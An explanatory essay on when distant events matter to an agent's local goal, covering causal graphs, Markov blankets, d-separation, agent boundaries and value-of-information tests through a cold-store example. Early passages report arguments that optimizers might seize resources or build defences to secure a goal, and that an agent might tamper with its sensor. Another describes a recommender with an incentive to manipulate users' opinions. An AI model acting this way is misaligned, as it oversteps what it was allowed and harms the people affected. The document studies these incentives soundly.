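# When distant events are irrelevant to an agent's local goal: Markov blankets, causal interfaces and conditional independence

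## What it means for the rest of the world to be irrelevant to a goal

An agent's goal is *local* when its success depends only on variables in a limited region of the world. Keeping one room at 20 degrees until morning is a local goal, while ending world hunger is not. A goal's *target variables* are the variables whose values determine success or failure, each at a particular place and time. For the room, they are its temperatures at each moment until morning. Most of what happens elsewhere, such as a traffic jam on another continent, seems irrelevant to them. Methods from causal inference, decision theory and physics can test this impression and sometimes show that it is wrong.

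Irrelevance can be causal or statistical. A distant event is causally irrelevant to the target if changing the event would not change the target. It is statistically irrelevant if learning about the event would not change the target's probabilities. Either can hold without the other. For example, a neighbour's outdoor thermometer is a good guide to the heat in the street, and so to the load on the room's air conditioner, but heating the thermometer with a lighter does not affect the room. Both forms depend on the *horizon*, the length of time over which the goal must hold. A storm over the ocean may be irrelevant to the room tonight but relevant next week.

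### Why an optimizer might look beyond its target

*The ground of optimization* (Alex Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and continues to do so despite perturbations. A program that finds the square root of two by repeated small corrections fits the definition, because it still arrives at the same answer if someone overwrites its current estimate halfway through. A team of builders in a closed chamber with food, power and materials also fits, because if someone removes a wall at night, the team puts it back the next day. Billiard balls in motion do not fit, because moving one changes where the balls come to rest.

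Flint assumes that the whole system is physically closed, as when his tree grows in a sealed block of space 100 metres on each side. For a local goal in an ordinary building, we have to show that closure rather than assume it. A large enough push can carry a system out of any basin, and many pushes come from outside. Flint also treats optimization as a matter of degree. A barrier will stop a ball from rolling to the bottom of a valley, but a robot with the goal of getting the ball there can lift it over. By this measure, a system that withstands more kinds of perturbation is a stronger optimizer, and one way to withstand a perturbation is to go out and remove its source.

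A reviewer commenting on Flint's post objected that a target set only sorts outcomes into good and bad, whereas agents more naturally have utility functions with many grades. But even with a yes-or-no target, an agent that maximizes expected utility has a graded quantity to increase, which is the probability of hitting the target. For example, it could raise the chance that a room stays in range from 99 percent to 99.9 percent.

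The argument that steering must spread outward starts from that last fraction. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a superintelligence that only wants one particular car to be red. It could still spend energy making extra sure of the colour, and build defences so that nobody could ever paint the car blue. This agent never becomes certain, so further checking always has some value, and the word "ever" means the goal has no end date. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, from AI Impacts, grants that maximizing many utility functions quickly leads to an interest in controlling everything, but makes an exception for agents that are easy to satiate or care only about the near future.

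In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow describes an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or enhancing its own cognition would delay the milk, so either would be irrational given that goal. Gallow objects more generally that people slide from "this would be useful to have" to "it is rational to pursue this". Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he does not value the wealth above the time it would take to get it.

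A weakness of the milk example is that delay matters only until the milk arrives. After that, an agent unsure whether it made the delivery could start hoarding computers to check. A goal of having milk on the doorstep at nine o'clock avoids this problem, since no action at ten can change where the milk was at nine.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most final goals, but he also proves that we often can't rank an agent's options by power unless we know something about what the agent wants. He argues that the claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Gallow's results are not all reassuring either, since he finds that instrumental rationality favours choices that leave less to chance.

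Both philosophers represent ignorance about an agent's goals by drawing its desires at random. A local goal would be a very unusual draw, because it gives exactly equal utility to any two outcomes that differ only outside the target region, and utility functions with such ties have zero volume in Tarsney's space. Results about most goals are therefore little evidence for or against the same conclusions about local goals. For a local goal, one has to check in each case whether acting outside the target region would change the target before the horizon ends, and whether that change would be worth what the agent gives up to make it.

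### A cold store as the working example

A controller has to keep a cold store within its temperature range for one day. The weather outside, O, is hot with probability 0.2 and mild otherwise. It determines the temperature of the store's outer wall, W, which is hot when the weather is hot and mild otherwise. The controller chooses a cooling level, A, which is low or high. T is whether the store stays in range.

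| Cooling level | Cost | Result if the wall is mild | Result if the wall is hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | Success | Failure |
| High | 0.1 | Success | Success with probability 0.9 |

Success is worth 1 and failure 0, so the controller's utility, U, is the value of T minus the cost of cooling. The example is artificially simple in that the weather can affect the store by only one route.

### Causal graphs and screening off

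A causal graph has a node for every variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The cold store's graph has five arrows: O → W, W → T, A → T, T → U and A → U. W and A are the *parents* of T, and T is their *child*. A variable's *descendants* are all the variables downstream of it, at any distance.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) sets out the formal version. Each variable's value is a function of its parents and a noise term. The noise terms are independent of one another, and the arrows never form a loop. Intervening on a variable means replacing its function with a constant. This removes the arrows into the variable but leaves the arrows out of it, which is why the lighter changes the thermometer reading but not the street. Decisions are the exception, because a decision has no function until the agent picks one. Arrows into a decision show what the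 agent observes before choosing. The decision A has no incoming arrows so far; an arrow from W to A would mean that the controller reads a wall sensor first.

Two variables X and Y are *conditionally independent* given Z when P(X, Y | Z) = P(X | Z) × P(Y | Z). For someone who knows Z, neither variable gives any further information about the other, and Z *screens off* X from Y. The phrase comes from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who used it in 1956 to analyse common causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (1999) illustrates his idea with two geysers about a mile apart that erupt at irregular intervals but usually at almost the same time, which suggests a common source. In the encyclopedia's version of Reichenbach's principle, if simultaneous events E and F occur together more often than they would by chance, so that P(E & F) > P(E) × P(F),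 then an earlier common cause C makes each of them more probable. The correlation disappears conditional on C, and also conditional on the absence of C.

For example, suppose the source is active half the time, and each geyser erupts with probability 0.8 when the source is active and 0.1 when it is not. Seeing one geyser erupt raises the probability that the other will erupt from 0.45 to about 0.72. For someone who already knows that the source is active, that probability is 0.8 whether or not they see the first geyser erupt.

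### Chains, forks and colliders

Judea Pearl, Dan Geiger and Thomas Verma, computer scientists at UCLA, devised a graphical test for such independences, called *d-separation*, in the mid-1980s, as the tutorial *D separation* recounts. The test examines the paths between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Each variable between the ends of a path is the middle variable of a chain, a fork or a collider.

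In a chain, X → Z → Y, knowing the middle variable blocks the path. Lecture slides from the University of Liverpool give the example of a student whose intelligence affects a grade, which affects a letter of recommendation. The probability that the student is highly intelligent starts at 0.3. A weak letter alone lowers it to 0.14, and a low grade alone lowers it to 0.079. Once the low grade is known, also learning of the weak letter leaves the probability at 0.079. The path from weather to wall to store is also a chain, so W screens off the weather from the store.

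The geysers form a fork, X ← Z → Y, and again knowing the middle variable blocks the path.

A collider, X → Z ← Y, behaves in the opposite way: the path is blocked while Z is unknown, and learning Z opens it. For example, two warehouses on different continents might each have an independent 0.1 chance of a power cut, with a head office that receives an alert if at least one of them loses power. Without the alert, learning whether one warehouse lost power doesn't change the probability that the other did. After an alert, the probability that the first warehouse lost power is 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53. If head office then learns that the second one lost power, that probability drops back to 0.1, even though neither warehouse has influenced the other. Learning a descendant of the collider has a similar effect, so an email about the alert also opens the path. The UCLA site Causal Analysis in Theory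 and Practice (2000) works through a case in which two variables lose their separation because the conditioning set contains a descendant of the collider between them.

Under the complete rule, as Everitt and colleagues state it, a set Z of variables blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in Z, or a collider where neither the middle variable nor any of its descendants is in Z. Z d-separates X from Y when it blocks every path between them. Learning more can therefore destroy an independence as well as create one, and a distant event can become informative about a target merely because of what the agent monitors.

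D-separation guarantees independence for every set of probabilities that fits the graph. Variables that are not d-separated may still be independent, because particular probabilities can produce independences that the arrows do not show. In the cold store, for example, the weather fixes the wall temperature, so a controller that knows O learns nothing more about T from W, although W acts directly on T. A purely statistical test could therefore treat the wall as irrelevant, even though cooling it on a hot day would help.

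### The Markov blanket

Pearl called a set of variables a *Markov blanket* of a chosen variable if knowing their values makes that variable independent of everything else in the graph. The textbook blanket consists of the variable's parents, its children and its children's other parents. Parents alone are not enough because, although they shield the variable from its other ancestors, effects are evidence about their causes, as the student's grade and letter show.

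The rule for paths explains why this set works. Any path out of a variable X starts through a parent or a child of X. A parent has an arrow pointing to X, so it cannot be a collider on the path, and knowing it blocks the path. On a path through a child, the next arrow may lead out of the child, which makes a chain, and knowing the child blocks it. Otherwise, the next arrow comes into the child from another of its parents, so the child is a collider and knowing it opens the path. The path then goes through that other parent, which cannot be a collider because it has an arrow pointing to the child, so knowing that parent blocks the path again.

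The blanket for T, the store's temperature, is W, A and U. If we add a thermometer reading that depends on both T and the state of a battery, the blanket also includes the reading and the battery, but still not the weather. The battery is included because a bad reading could come from either the temperature or the battery.

That independence holds only for someone who knows the values of the variables in the blanket. A controller without a wall sensor is missing one of them, so a weather forecast would still change its estimate of success. Even when the blanket screens off the weather, the weather still affects what happens in the store. The blanket is also a feature of a graph that somebody has drawn, and researchers dispute what it corresponds to in a real organism or machine.

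### Three questions about a distant variable

When people call something far away irrelevant to an agent's goal, they may be answering any of these questions:

- Is the variable part of the goal? It is if utility changes with the variable while everything else that bears on utility stays fixed.
- Is it worth knowing? The *value of information* is the gain in the best achievable expected utility from observing the variable before deciding.
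- Is it worth influencing? The *value of control* is the gain in the best achievable expected utility from being able to set how the variable behaves. The agent has an *instrumental control incentive* only if its decision can also affect utility through that variable.

The answers can differ for the same variable, so each question needs its own test. Everitt and colleagues give examples. A university uses a model to predict applicants' grades, and the model's only goal is accuracy. An applicant's high school is not part of that goal and the prediction cannot change it, but it is still worth knowing. A recommender system that maximizes clicks has no goal concerning its users' opinions, but it has an incentive to influence them because its posts alter the opinions and the opinions alter the clicks. The opinions users held beforehand would be worth setting if the system could set them, but its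 decision comes too late to affect them.

The weather in the cold-store example is also relevant in some senses but not in others. It is not part of the controller's utility. Whether a forecast is useful depends on what else the controller can observe. The controller would do better on mild days than on hot ones, but it has no way to influence the weather in this graph.

An agent can also change a variable that it has no incentive to control. Everitt and colleagues deliberately exclude side effects from their definition. Even if every optimal policy alters a variable in the same way, there is no incentive to control that variable if it doesn't affect utility. For example, the cold store's compressor blows warm air into the alley behind the building. If the alley has no influence on the store, the controller has no reason to heat the alley or to avoid heating it.

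## Choosing the target variables and finding their boundary

The instruction "keep the store cold today" doesn't specify which variables decide success. We can divide the day into 24 hours and let Tₜ be the air temperature at one sensor bracket in the store at the end of hour t. The controller succeeds if T₁ through T₂₄ are all between 2 and 8 degrees. The T of the working example, which was either success or failure, is a function of these 24 target variables.

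Writing the goal this way means choosing between the temperature of the air and that of the milk. Air warms within minutes of someone opening the door, while a crate of milk takes hours, so the same day can be a failure for the air and a success for the milk. The goal must also specify whether the target moves with the milk when workers load it onto a lorry. If the target is fixed to the bracket, it stays behind, and an empty store at 4 degrees counts as a success. If it is fixed to the milk, anything that affects the lorry can affect the goal.

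The horizon depends on where the list ends. A list that stops at T₂₄ excludes tomorrow, while a list with no end covers times late enough for slow influences, such as damp in the insulation or the price of electricity, to affect the targets.

### Measuring locality by distance

*Locality of goals* (Adam Shimi, 2020) proposes measuring a goal's locality by the smallest ball, centred on the system, that contains everything one would have to look at to check whether the system has met the goal. Locality is inversely proportional to the ball's radius. Getting one's own sensor to read 23 is about as local as a goal can be. Keeping a room at 23 °C is less local, and ridding the world of cancer deaths is even less so.

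Shimi started from a remark about thermostats by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A simple thermostat would work just as well if connected to a water tank or a train's speed control, so its goal concerns the state of its input rather than heat or rooms. A device with a camera, a position sensor and some ability to reason would react to the change, so its goal is more plausibly about the room. Shimi thinks a system with a very local goal might tamper with its own sensor, while one with a far-reaching goal might acquire resources or destroy things that nobody told it to protect.

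The ball can also extend through time, which gives a measure of how short-sighted a goal is. Shimi separates this from whether the goal ever ends. His example is a goal of eating an ice cream within four hours of every moment, before or after. Checking the goal at any one moment means looking only four hours each way, but the goal never ends, so its horizon is unlimited and a storm next month matters if it could close the ice cream shop.

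A commenter on the post objected that, for almost any goal about the environment, the distance one might have to look has no upper limit. Someone could move a room across the continent, or split it into four pieces and send each to a separate galaxy. The commenter also argued that distance doesn't capture size, since a single vase on the far side of the galaxy gets the same locality as the entire galaxy, and suggested covering the relevant places with several small balls and adding up their radii. If the goal is to be certain of having eaten an ice cream, no radius is large enough, because a magician or a virtual-reality machine could have faked the evidence. One would have to choose a probability p and ask how far the system must look to be more than p sure.

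Listing variables by place and time deals with distance and size, since the list can include one vase in another galaxy and nothing in between. It also requires deciding whether the target moves with the room, although a target that does may still end up far away. Whether certainty is itself a target depends on the agent's goal. A controller whose utility depends on T₁ to T₂₄ does not have the further goal of being sure of those temperatures, so a second thermometer is worth having only if its reading could lead the controller to choose a different cooling level. An agent that wants to be certain has its own beliefs among its target variables, and some possible evidence could always shift them.

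Even with these repairs, the ball shows only where the target is. The weather lies outside the ball for the cold store because you can check the indoor temperature without observing the weather, but the weather still determines whether low cooling succeeds.

### Why behaviour does not reveal whether a goal is local

We might hope to find out whether a goal is local by watching the agent. John Wentworth, a researcher in agent foundations, gave an argument that this cannot work. Sort the variables in the agent's model into observations X_O, actions X_A and latent variables X_L, which the agent never sees. The utility u(X) may depend on all of them. At each decision the agent knows the observations so far, o, and picks the action a with the highest value of

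E[u(X) | o, do(a)],

where do(a) means that the agent sets the action itself. We can take this average in two stages, first over the latent variables for each complete record of observations and actions, and then over the records. Call the result of the first stage

u′(X_O, X_A) = E[u(X) | X_O, X_A].

Then E[u(X) | o, do(a)] = E[u′(X_O, X_A) | o, do(a)] for every action, so an agent with utility u′ ranks its actions the same way as an agent with utility u. This step requires that nothing hidden affects the actions except through the observations. Otherwise, seeing an action would give evidence about the latent variables that deliberately setting it would not.

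In the cold store example, a controller without a wall sensor observes nothing, and its only action is to set the cooling level. Averaging over the weather gives u′ = 0.8 for low cooling and 0.98 − 0.1 = 0.88 for high cooling, so an agent that wants to keep the store in range at a low cost chooses high. So does an agent that assigns 0.88 to the high setting of its dial and 0.8 to the low setting, and has no preferences about the store. The second agent's goal is about as local as a goal can be on Shimi's measure, but the two agents behave identically.

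We can rewrite any goal in terms of nearby variables, even one about distant events. Suppose an agent that works through a computer terminal wants to end world hunger. If we average its utility over everything it can't see, we get a function of what appears on the screen and which keys it presses. An agent with this rewritten utility would send the same messages, hire the same people and have the same effects on distant countries. So a goal defined only over nearby variables can still lead to wide-ranging action.

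However, the rewritten utility u′ depends on the agent's beliefs. If the probability of a hot day fell from 0.2 to 0.05, u′ would change to 0.95 for low cooling and 0.895 for high cooling, even though the agent's preferences about the store had not changed. The rewriting also holds only for the observations and actions the agent already has. A weather forecast looks worthless under u′, which does not include the weather, but under u it would let the controller save the cost of cooling on mild days. To work out what an agent would gain from an extra observation or action, we therefore have to start from u or recalculate u′ with the addition included. We cannot infer u from behaviour in one fixed decision problem, so it has to come from knowledge of how the agent works or from an assumption about its goal.

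### A boundary for the whole horizon

Once we have the target variables, we can look for their *causal interface*, the boundary variables through which every outside influence on the target must pass. On a causal graph, we decide which variables count as inside, find every arrow that enters from outside, and collect the variables where those arrows start. If a chain of arrows from outside can still reach a target variable without passing through the collection, the collection is incomplete. In the simple graph of the cold store, the interface is the wall W and the cooling level A. Unlike a Markov blanket, the interface leaves out the target's effects, such as a thermometer display, because the display doesn't affect the target unless someone reads it and turns the dial.

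The simple graph also treats the day as a single moment. In a store with a thermostat, the temperature and the cooling affect each other, forming a loop, which causal graphs do not allow. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues) notes that the usual remedy is to give each variable a time index. The temperature at two o'clock then affects the cooling at two o'clock, which affects the temperature at three. This is called unrolling the graph.

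For example, suppose that each hour the store's temperature closes a tenth of the gap to the wall's temperature Wₜ, now measured in degrees, and that the cooling removes Cₜ degrees:

Tₜ₊₁ = 0.9 Tₜ + 0.1 Wₜ − Cₜ

Substituting each hour's equation into the next gives the temperature after n hours:

Tₙ = 0.9ⁿ T₀ + the sum, for t from 0 to n − 1, of 0.9ⁿ⁻¹⁻ᵗ × (0.1 Wₜ − Cₜ)

The right-hand side contains the starting temperature and each hour's wall temperature and cooling. Together these values are the interface for the day, and the wall temperature at noon is only one part of it. Older values count for less, and a wall temperature from ten hours before the latest one has about 35 percent of the latest one's weight (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

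A boundary taken at one moment fails because it leaves out the boundary's later values. Suppose that at noon the wall is mild, and there is a 0.2 probability that a warm front is approaching. The probability that the wall will be hot in the afternoon is 0.9 if a front is approaching and 0.05 if not. Someone who knows only the noon wall temperature should put the probability of a hot wall in the afternoon at 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22. Learning that a front is approaching raises it to 0.9. Someone who also knows the afternoon's wall temperatures learns nothing more about the store from news of the front.

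Past events can also make a boundary fail if it includes only present states. If the store has a concrete floor, the floor absorbs heat on a hot morning and releases it for hours. By noon the wall may have cooled, but a record of the morning's weather still helps predict how warm the floor is, and so the store's temperature in the afternoon. In *Embracing sensorimotor history*, Virgo, Rosas and Biehl (2022) argue that for systems that sense and act, we rarely have reason to assume that the inside and outside are independent given the present state of the sensors and actuators, and often have reason to assume they are dependent. Given the whole history of those states, the inside and outside are independent under mild assumptions.

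A full history can often be compressed. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) treat two pasts as equivalent if they give the same probabilities for what comes next. The resulting classes are the coarsest summary of the past that loses no predictive power. In the store without the concrete floor, all histories that leave the air at 5 degrees are equivalent for predicting how the store will respond to later wall temperatures and cooling, so one thermometer reading can replace the whole past. With the floor, it takes two readings. Rosas and colleagues warn that when part of the system is unobserved, such a summary is guaranteed to predict what comes next, but it may not show what would happen if someone intervened.

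Influence can also run both ways across the boundary. Cold air in the store cools the wall, which makes the wall a collider between the store and the weather. If the wall is warmer than expected, learning that the day is mild rather than hot makes it more likely that the store is warm. The weather still affects the store only through the wall, so the causal interface has not changed. But to screen off information about the wider weather, we also need to know the temperature just outside the wall.

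### Directed blankets

Andrew Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022) defines the boundary of a living system in a way that separates inward from outward influence. It divides the world at each time step into the system's interior, or viscera (V), the environment (E), and a two-part boundary. The environment mainly controls the passive boundary (P), and the viscera mainly control the active boundary (Q). For instance, light reaches a person's brain through the eyes, and the person's intentions reach the world through speech and movement. From one step to the next, the environment should not directly affect V or Q, and the viscera should not directly affect P or E.

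Critch assumes that this holds only approximately, and he measures the failures with conditional mutual information. I(X; Y | Z) is the average of log[P(X, Y | Z) / (P(X | Z) × P(Y | Z))]. It is zero exactly when X and Y are independent given Z, and it grows as X becomes more informative about Y for someone who already knows Z. *Infiltration* is the information that gets in past the boundary:

I(Vₜ₊₁, Qₜ₊₁; Eₜ | Vₜ, Qₜ, Pₜ)

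*Exfiltration* is the information that gets out past it:

I(Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁; Vₜ | Eₜ, Qₜ, Pₜ)

Critch combines the values for all time steps into one number, such as their average or maximum. He also considers a decision rule that predicts the next state of the viscera and the active boundary from V, Q and P alone. If such a rule describes the system perfectly, infiltration must be zero, because knowing the environment could not improve the prediction.

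Real boundaries let some influences through. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023), a plain-language account of Critch's scheme, gives the examples of airborne viruses, which affect people in ways they cannot control, and brain waves, which spread outwards from the head. *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization* (2025) gives each point in space a degree of separation between 0 and 1. In a cold store, for example, separation would be greater behind a thick wall than beside a badly fitting door.

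For a local goal, infiltration is the more important of the two measures. In the cold store, we can treat the air and goods as the viscera and the wall as the passive boundary. Infiltration is then how much knowing the weather improves a prediction of the next hour's temperature for someone who already knows the state of the wall, the cooling and the present temperature. A gap under the door would make infiltration positive. Cold that leaks out matters to the goal only if its effects come back in.

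Scott Garrabrant, who had developed a related way of dividing agents from environments, commented that he used to think of the separation as symmetric, and that he had learned from the post how important this mistake was. He objected to dividing the boundary into an active and a passive part, because both sides, or neither, may control some of its features. Critch suggested deciding which side controls each feature more by using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. For example, both the weather and the indoor air affect a wall, but classifying the wall as active or passive does not change whether anything bypasses it.

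A measured infiltration of zero doesn't show that the environment can't affect the target, because mutual information depends on how much the environment varies. If the weather were always the same, it would carry no information, and infiltration would be zero even with the door wide open, although a hot day would still spoil the milk. To test for causal separation, we have to ask what would happen if the weather changed, including to values that nobody has recorded.

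### Following a target that moves

The room that someone carries off is a problem for Markov blankets as well as for balls. Abram Demski, another researcher in agent foundations, gave an argument for this that he credited to Sam Eisenstat. It uses a causal graph of physics, in which each variable describes one small region of space at one time. A Markov blanket is a fixed set of these variables. If an object stays still or moves along a predictable path, we can choose the variables that surround its path. But a grasshopper might jump left or right depending on what it senses. A set that surrounds only the left-hand path misses the grasshopper whenever it jumps right, while a set that surrounds both paths encloses a lot of empty air.

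Finding out which way the grasshopper jumped does not help, because a blanket is a property of the whole probability distribution before anyone learns particular values. We could instead draw a graph with one node for the grasshopper wherever it goes, but we would have to pick out the grasshopper first, and then we would no longer need a blanket to find it.

Wentworth accepted this as an objection to what he called structural blankets, which consist of nodes in a given graph. In a comment on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, he replied that the general definition requires only variables that make inside and outside independent, and that these can be complicated functions of the underlying nodes. One such variable could be the temperature of the grasshopper's skin, wherever the skin is. Wentworth admitted that he did not have a complete account of how to handle such moving references.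 Demski then withdrew his general claim, saying he had unnecessarily assumed that a blanket must fit neatly onto a causal model. He still thought the looser definition had a drawback, because variables constructed this way do not automatically have the causal properties Critch wanted, such as a distinction between input and output.

For milk on a lorry, a suitable boundary variable is the temperature of the air touching the milk, wherever the milk is. If we know this temperature at every moment, traffic reports and weather forecasts add no information about how fast the milk is warming. But "set the air around the milk to 4 degrees" could mean cooling the lorry or carrying the milk into a refrigerator, and these interventions have different costs and side effects. To ask about control, we need to add the milk's location to the graph, with arrows from everything that can move the milk. A target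 fixed to a bracket on the wall doesn't need this extra variable.

### Is a boundary in the world or in the model?

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues have made Markov blankets central to the free-energy principle, a theory of living things. The theory describes organisms as systems that minimize free energy, an upper bound on how surprising their observations are. Da Costa, Friston, Heins and Pavliotis (2021), for example, model the interface between a system and its environment as a Markov blanket, and derive conditions under which states inside the blanket encode information about states outside it.

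Bruineberg and colleagues argue that this literature conflates two ideas. A *Pearl blanket* is a set of nodes in a statistical model, and a scientist uses it to simplify calculations. A *Friston blanket* is supposed to be a real boundary between an organism and its surroundings. They accept that Pearl blankets are useful but deny that this shows Friston blankets exist. Showing that would require further assumptions about what the world is like.

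Bruineberg and colleagues discuss Friston's 2013 simulation of a "primordial soup" of interacting particles. The procedure takes the eight most densely connected nodes as the internal states, then finds their Markov blanket. The particles in this blanket form a ring that looks rather like a cell membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues point out that the network includes the simulation's electrochemical influences but ignores its Newtonian forces, without justification. The blanket also depends on which nodes someone has labelled as internal, so it can't determine which nodes are internal.

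The knee-jerk reflex illustrates a further problem. A tap from a doctor's hammer and a command from the patient's cortex can both activate the spinal neurons that make the leg kick. If we take the cortical command as the inside, the spinal neurons are its child and the hammer is that child's other parent, so the hammer in the doctor's hand belongs to the Markov blanket of the patient's own command. A finer model would also change the answer, because we can always find a closer cause. The hammer really strikes a tendon, which stretches a muscle, which sends a signal to the spine.

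The paper drew 35 published commentaries, including the one by Virgo and colleagues on sensorimotor history. Another commentator argued that we should not expect a general theory of agents to yield a single boundary, and that relying on extra assumptions is neither arbitrary nor a reason to regard blankets as mere tools. In *The Emperor Is Naked* (2022), Bruineberg and colleagues responded to the commentaries and criticized the indiscriminate use of both Markov blankets and the free-energy principle.

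Some of these difficulties are less serious for a local goal than for a theory of organisms. The goal specifies the target variables, so we do not have to use the blanket to discover what is inside. We also do not need to find the closest possible cause. The outer surface of the wall, its inner surface and the layer of air next to it can each serve as the store's boundary, provided that every outside influence passes through the one we choose.

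Whoever draws the graph chooses its variables, but leaving out an arrow is a claim about the world that can be false. The cold store's graph has no arrow directly from the weather to the store, which implies that if someone held the wall at a fixed temperature, a change in the weather would not affect the store. An engineer could test this by heating or cooling the wall to the same temperature on days with different weather. If a worker props the loading door open, the claim is false, and the interface has to include the air that comes through the door.

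## Testing whether the agent gains by knowing about the outside

Suppose an engineer has confirmed that the weather affects the cold store only through its wall. A weather forecast may still be worth paying for, depending on what the controller already observes and how far in advance it has to set the cooling.

### Causal influence diagrams

A *causal influence diagram* is a causal graph with three kinds of node. *Decision nodes* are the agent's choices, *utility nodes* are the quantities whose expected sum the agent tries to maximize, and *structure nodes* are all the other variables. Utility nodes have no children. In the cold store example, A is a decision node, U is a utility node, and O, W and T are structure nodes. An arrow into a decision node is an *information link*, and a *policy* is a rule that turns the agent's observations into a choice.

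We calculate a variable's value of information by comparing the best expected utility with and without an information link from that variable to the decision. In an example from *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022), an agent gets a utility of 1 if it matches a random bit. If 0 and 1 are equally likely, the agent's best expected utility is 1 when it sees the bit and 0.5 when it doesn't, so the bit's value of information is 0.5.

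In the cold store, a controller without a wall sensor must choose the same cooling level every day. As we saw earlier, its best choice is high cooling, with an expected utility of 0.88. With a sensor, the controller can choose low cooling when the wall is mild, for a utility of 1, and high cooling when the wall is hot, for 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Its expected utility rises to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, so the sensor is worth 0.08. If the controller already has the sensor, a forecast adds nothing, because it would never change the controller's choice.

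This calculation makes sense only for variables that the decision does not affect. *Efficient Value of Information Computation* (2013) notes that an agent cannot observe the consequences of a decision before making it. We can therefore calculate what the controller would gain from observing O and W before it acts, but not T, which depends on its action.

### The graphical test

Everitt and colleagues give a test that needs only the graph. They add a link from a variable X to the decision D, then check whether D and the agent's other observations d-separate X from every utility node downstream of D. If they do, X has no value of information.

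We can apply this to the forecast when the controller has a wall sensor. After we add the link O → A, the weather has several routes to utility:

- The route O → W → T → U is a chain, and the observed wall temperature W blocks it.
- Routes that go forward through the new link, such as O → A → T → U, are also chains, and the decision A blocks them.
- On the route O → A ← W → T → U, A is a collider, so knowing A opens the path there. But the path then goes through W, which blocks it.

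The forecast is therefore worthless. If we take away the sensor, nothing blocks the first route, and the forecast can have value.

Utility that the decision cannot affect does not change the test's result. If the controller's utility also included the profits of an ice cream company, a forecast would help it predict those profits but not choose a cooling level.

The test is *sound*, meaning a variable it rules out has no value of information under any probabilities that fit the graph. To see why, suppose an optimal policy uses both the wall sensor and the forecast. If the controller instead ignores the real forecast and always acts as if the forecast were mild, it does just as well, because the weather makes no difference to the chance of success given the wall temperature and the cooling level.

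The test is also *complete*. If it does not rule a variable out, then observing that variable would raise the best expected utility under some probabilities that fit the graph, though perhaps not under the ones we have. For example, the test does not rule out a wall sensor for a controller that already has a perfect forecast, but the sensor adds nothing because the weather fixes the wall temperature. The sensor could help if lorries sometimes parked against the wall and warmed it.

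Everitt and colleagues say theirs is the first correct proof of completeness. They criticize an earlier attempt for showing only that utility depends statistically on the observation, which does not prove that the observation would help the agent choose. For example, the controller could always choose high cooling if it were free, and would never choose it if it cost more than 0.9. In both cases the wall sensor would help predict whether the store stays in range but would not help the controller choose. The sensor is worth most, 0.144, when high cooling costs 0.18, because then a controller without a sensor has no reason to prefer either setting.

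We have to repeat the test whenever the agent gains a new source of information, because a new observation can also give value to something that had none. Suppose the controller has no wall sensor but receives an encrypted forecast. The sender tosses a fair coin and reverses the forecast if the coin lands heads. Neither the message nor the coin is useful alone, because the message "hot" is equally likely in either kind of weather and the coin has nothing to do with the weather. But a controller that has the message would gain 0.08 from learning the result of the toss. The message is a collider between the coin and the weather, so observing it opens a path from the coin to the store. The completeness proof that van Merwijk and colleagues describe uses the same kind of scrambling.

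### Responding to a variable without knowing it

A controller with a wall sensor gains nothing from a weather forecast, but its cooling still depends on the weather. Everitt and colleagues have a separate concept for this, the *response incentive*. A variable has one if, under every optimal policy, some intervention on the variable would change the decision in at least some circumstances. The test is to delete the information links from observations that the graph shows to be worthless, and then look for a directed path from the variable to the decision.

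With the wall sensor, the path O → W → A remains, so the weather can have a response incentive even though it has no value of information. It does have a response incentive in the cold store, because the best policy chooses high cooling only on hot days. Without the sensor, a forecast would be worth 0.08, but the weather has no response incentive because no path leads from it to the decision.

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) describes a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. The lecturer knows how many graduate students are in the class, which affects attendance, and so has an incentive to respond to that number (a "response incentive"). The lecturer also knows the reviews of a recent paper, but these don't affect the students' test results. Illness among the students does matter, but the lecturer can't know about it in advance. In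 another example, a pilot would benefit from knowing the plane's altitude even if the altitude sensors were broken beyond repair, so value of information alone can overstate what shapes an agent's behaviour.

A controller's cooling can follow the weather without the controller modelling the weather, and a controller that does not respond to the weather may still have a use for information about it. In the university example from Everitt and colleagues, hiding applicants' high schools from the grade predictor removes its response incentive for race. But race then has positive value of information, so the predictor would use any other input that correlated with it. Similarly, a cold-store controller without a wall sensor could use a compressor's power reading if the reading tracked the heat outside.

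### Deciding a day ahead

Now suppose the controller has to set tomorrow's cooling today. It can read today's wall temperature, but that cannot block the influence of tomorrow's weather, which acts through tomorrow's wall temperature. If tomorrow's weather is independent of today's, the best expected utility is again 0.88. A perfect forecast would raise it to 0.96, so the forecast is now worth 0.08. The same forecast would be worthless to a controller that could wait until tomorrow and read the wall temperature then. A delay between choosing and acting can therefore give an agent a reason to look beyond the boundary, and faster equipment can remove that reason by shortening the delay.

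Real forecasts are sometimes wrong. If the controller thinks a hot day has probability p, low cooling gives an expected utility of 1 − p and high cooling gives 0.9 − 0.1p. High cooling is better when p is more than 1/9, or about 0.11. If a forecast is right 90 percent of the time in both kinds of weather, p is about 0.03 after a forecast of mild weather, so low cooling is better. Having the forecast raises the controller's expected utility by 0.056.

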